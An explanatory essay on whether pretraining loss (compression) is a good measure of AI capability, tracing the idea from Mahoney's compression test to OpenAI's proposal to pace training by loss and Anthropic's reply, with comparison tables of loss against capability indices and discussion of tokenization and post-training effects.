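Matthew Mahoney's 1999 paper *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* proposed replacing the human judges in the Turing test with a compressor. Mahoney, a computer scientist, complained that the Turing test was expensive, that nobody could repeat it exactly, and that its result could depend on whether the judges were computer experts or children. His test measures how many bits per character an encoder needs to compress ordinary text using the machine's language model. He counted a machine as having artificial intelligence if it needed 1.3 bits per character or less.

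The threshold came from experiments, published in 1951 and 1978, in which volunteers guessed English text one character at a time. Their success implied that English text, written only in capital letters and spaces, contains at most about 1.3 bits of information per character. The best program Mahoney knew of needed 1.87 bits per character.

Mahoney argued that predicting text takes the same knowledge as conversation. To continue "roses are r_", it helps to know that a vowel usually follows an initial "r", that an adjective often follows "are", that roses have colours, and that they are typically red. Filling in "The largest state in the U.S. is ___" is much the same problem as answering "What is the largest state in the U.S.?" Mahoney also scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping letters, words or phrases, and found that the better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning.

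He also proves that compression is a stricter test than the Turing test. If 60% of people name tea as their favourite hot drink and 40% name coffee, and the judge knows these figures, a machine that always answers "tea" gives the likelier answer every time. Over many such questions, it will seem more human than real people do, which may be part of how a machine can beat people at Turing's game. As a compressor, the same machine is useless, because it gives "coffee" no probability and so has an infinite loss the first time the word appears. The best compressor gives tea 60% and coffee 40%.

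But the proof is about a perfect compressor, and Mahoney's threshold of 1.3 bits is an average. A machine could reach it by being much better than people at spelling and common phrases while being worse at facts. The threshold is a reasonable guess at where human-level prediction lies, but the proof doesn't show that a machine that reaches it would pass Turing's test.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI measured the loss of its pretrained models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on the essay, lists the losses with the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The third column shows each loss as the probability the model typically gave the actual next token.

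| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Current models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

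The improvement from 37% to 47% between the first ChatGPT and a model that can produce new mathematics is larger than it looks, because it compounds with each token. If both models split the text into the same tokens, the newer one assigns a file of 1,000 tokens a probability about 10^100 times higher. Its loss of 0.76 is about 1.1 bits per token, and a token usually covers several characters, so the model is far below Mahoney's 1.3 bits per character. It hasn't strictly passed his test, because the loss was measured on program code, which is more repetitive than a novel.

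Pachocki prefers this measure to benchmarks because models soon reach the top of a benchmark, whereas the loss has stayed a usable scale for years. According to KIberblick, he says that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki says he doesn't know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

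Someone matched the abilities in the table to the levels afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which level. So the record supports a rough expectation that lower loss will bring new abilities, but not a prediction of which ability will appear at a loss of 0.69.

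Part of the difficulty is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them take much thought to predict. Suppose a page has 500 tokens, one of which is the answer to a sum. If a model learns to add, and its probability for that token rises from 10% to 90%, the average loss on the page falls by about 0.004. If its probability for each of 100 routine tokens, such as brackets and commas, rises from 90% to 95% instead, the loss falls by about 0.011, more than twice as much.

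Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer happens to choose for a variable. A fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.6, but only an eighth if it were 0.3. Equal falls in loss may therefore not correspond to equal changes in anything else.

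### Equal loss, unequal ability

The most damaging concession is that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. OpenAI measures the loss after pretraining, before reinforcement learning has taught the model to solve problems at length. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main point in the company's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he argued that it can't serve as a limit on its own.

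oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the reply, gives figures that set loss beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many benchmarks. The last column below adds the scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
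| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 | 142 |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ranges for GPT-4o cover three releases.)

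GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model or on very similar ones. Yet o1 scores about 15 points higher on Epoch's index, which is most of a year's progress for the leading models. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores about ten points lower. Epoch's margins of error don't overlap in either comparison, so noise in the index is unlikely to explain the gaps.

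The same thing happened over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that period, scores on Epoch's index rose by 26 points, from 126 for GPT-4 at its release to 152 for GPT-5.2. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss had fallen by 0.08 while the index rose by about 7 points, from 119.

The loss has since begun to fall quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says it had little held-out text to measure with.

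One comparison in the table supports Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without the long reasoning that o1 and o3 were trained to do, and the one with the lower loss scores seven to ten points higher. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* appeared before the first reasoning models, and its title fairly describes how things looked then. Loss seems a good guide to which of two models is more capable if their later training is similar.

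### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of recent progress the loss does not capture. He used 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, so he could measure the loss of each underlying pretrained model himself. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date.

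The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. It predicts that, of two models with the same loss, the one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year during the reasoning era, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

The release date in this formula stands for everything that changed apart from the loss. That includes better reinforcement learning, but it would also include training aimed at the benchmarks, which raises the index without making a model more capable elsewhere. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. The share doesn't seem to be fixed, since nearly all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came at an almost constant loss.

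### Different tokens and different text

Loss figures from different companies aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Model A gave "chocolate" a probability of 4%. If it had split the word in two, it might have given "choc" 5% and then "olate" 80%, which multiply to the same 4%. The whole sentence is as probable as before, but the loss is now averaged over four tokens instead of three. The loss drops from 2.30 to 1.73 and the perplexity from 10 to 5.6, although the model predicts no better. Mowshowitz raises the same worry about OpenAI's curve, because GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4.

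This is easy to fix by counting bits per character, as Mahoney did, or by making a similar adjustment, as Ivanov did. The choice of text is harder to settle. The two companies each use their own data and units, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, so Kaplan accepts that only the shapes of their curves can be compared. OpenAI's use of code might also make recent models look better than they are, because they train on more code than older ones did. Ivanov found little sign of this in open-weight models. He measured loss on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and got nearly the same result with each.

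A developer could also raise the loss deliberately. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, however capable the model is. Nobody would build such a model, but it shows that loss can be completely unrelated to ability, as Block's machine showed for good answers.

### Still a score for output

Loss has advantages over earlier measures. Nobody has to judge whether an answer is sensible, because the correct answer is the next token in the text. Someone still has to choose the text, but there is no need to draw up a list of tasks. And unlike Kolmogorov complexity, a computer can calculate it.

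Loss is calculated only from the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens. Those probabilities are outputs, so loss doesn't measure what is inside the model, even though "compression" sounds like a fact about how a system stores its information. The probabilities reveal more than finished answers do, as Hu and Frank's experiments on grammar showed, but they don't show the steps that produced them. Block could have given his machine a stored list of probabilities for every possible text, and it would have had the lowest possible loss. Two real networks could also have equal losses while one used a few general methods and the other used many narrow ones.

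The measure should therefore appeal more to a behaviourist about intelligence than to a believer in psychologism. Even Pachocki relies on other behaviour to justify it. He trusts the loss because new abilities appeared when it fell.

### Does later training add ability or draw it out?

The gap between GPT-4o and o1 may exist because the loss misses a large part of intelligence, which reinforcement learning adds. Or pretraining may have already given GPT-4o the ability, and later training made it usable. Raschka takes roughly the second view. He says pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

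Reinforcement learning offers some support for this view, because it can only reward answers that a model already produces occasionally. The ability to write out working also matters. To predict the last number in "47 × 86 = 4,042", a pretrained model has to produce it at once, since ordinary text rarely includes the working. A reasoning model can do the multiplication in stages. The loss measures only how well a model predicts without working, so it could stay the same while performance with working improved enormously.

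But "drawing out" can cover large changes. A pretrained model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If later training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 60% of the time. None of the steps is new, but anyone who relied on the model would say it had gained an ability. That would be fair, because much of what people mean by reasoning is reliably carrying a long argument through to the end.

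The two explanations make different predictions about individual steps. Researchers could take a problem that only the reasoning model solves, give the pretrained model the correct working before each step, and check whether it assigns that step a substantial probability. High probabilities throughout would mean that later training had mostly improved how the model chains steps together. Any step that the pretrained model almost never produced, however researchers presented the problem, would have to come from the later training.
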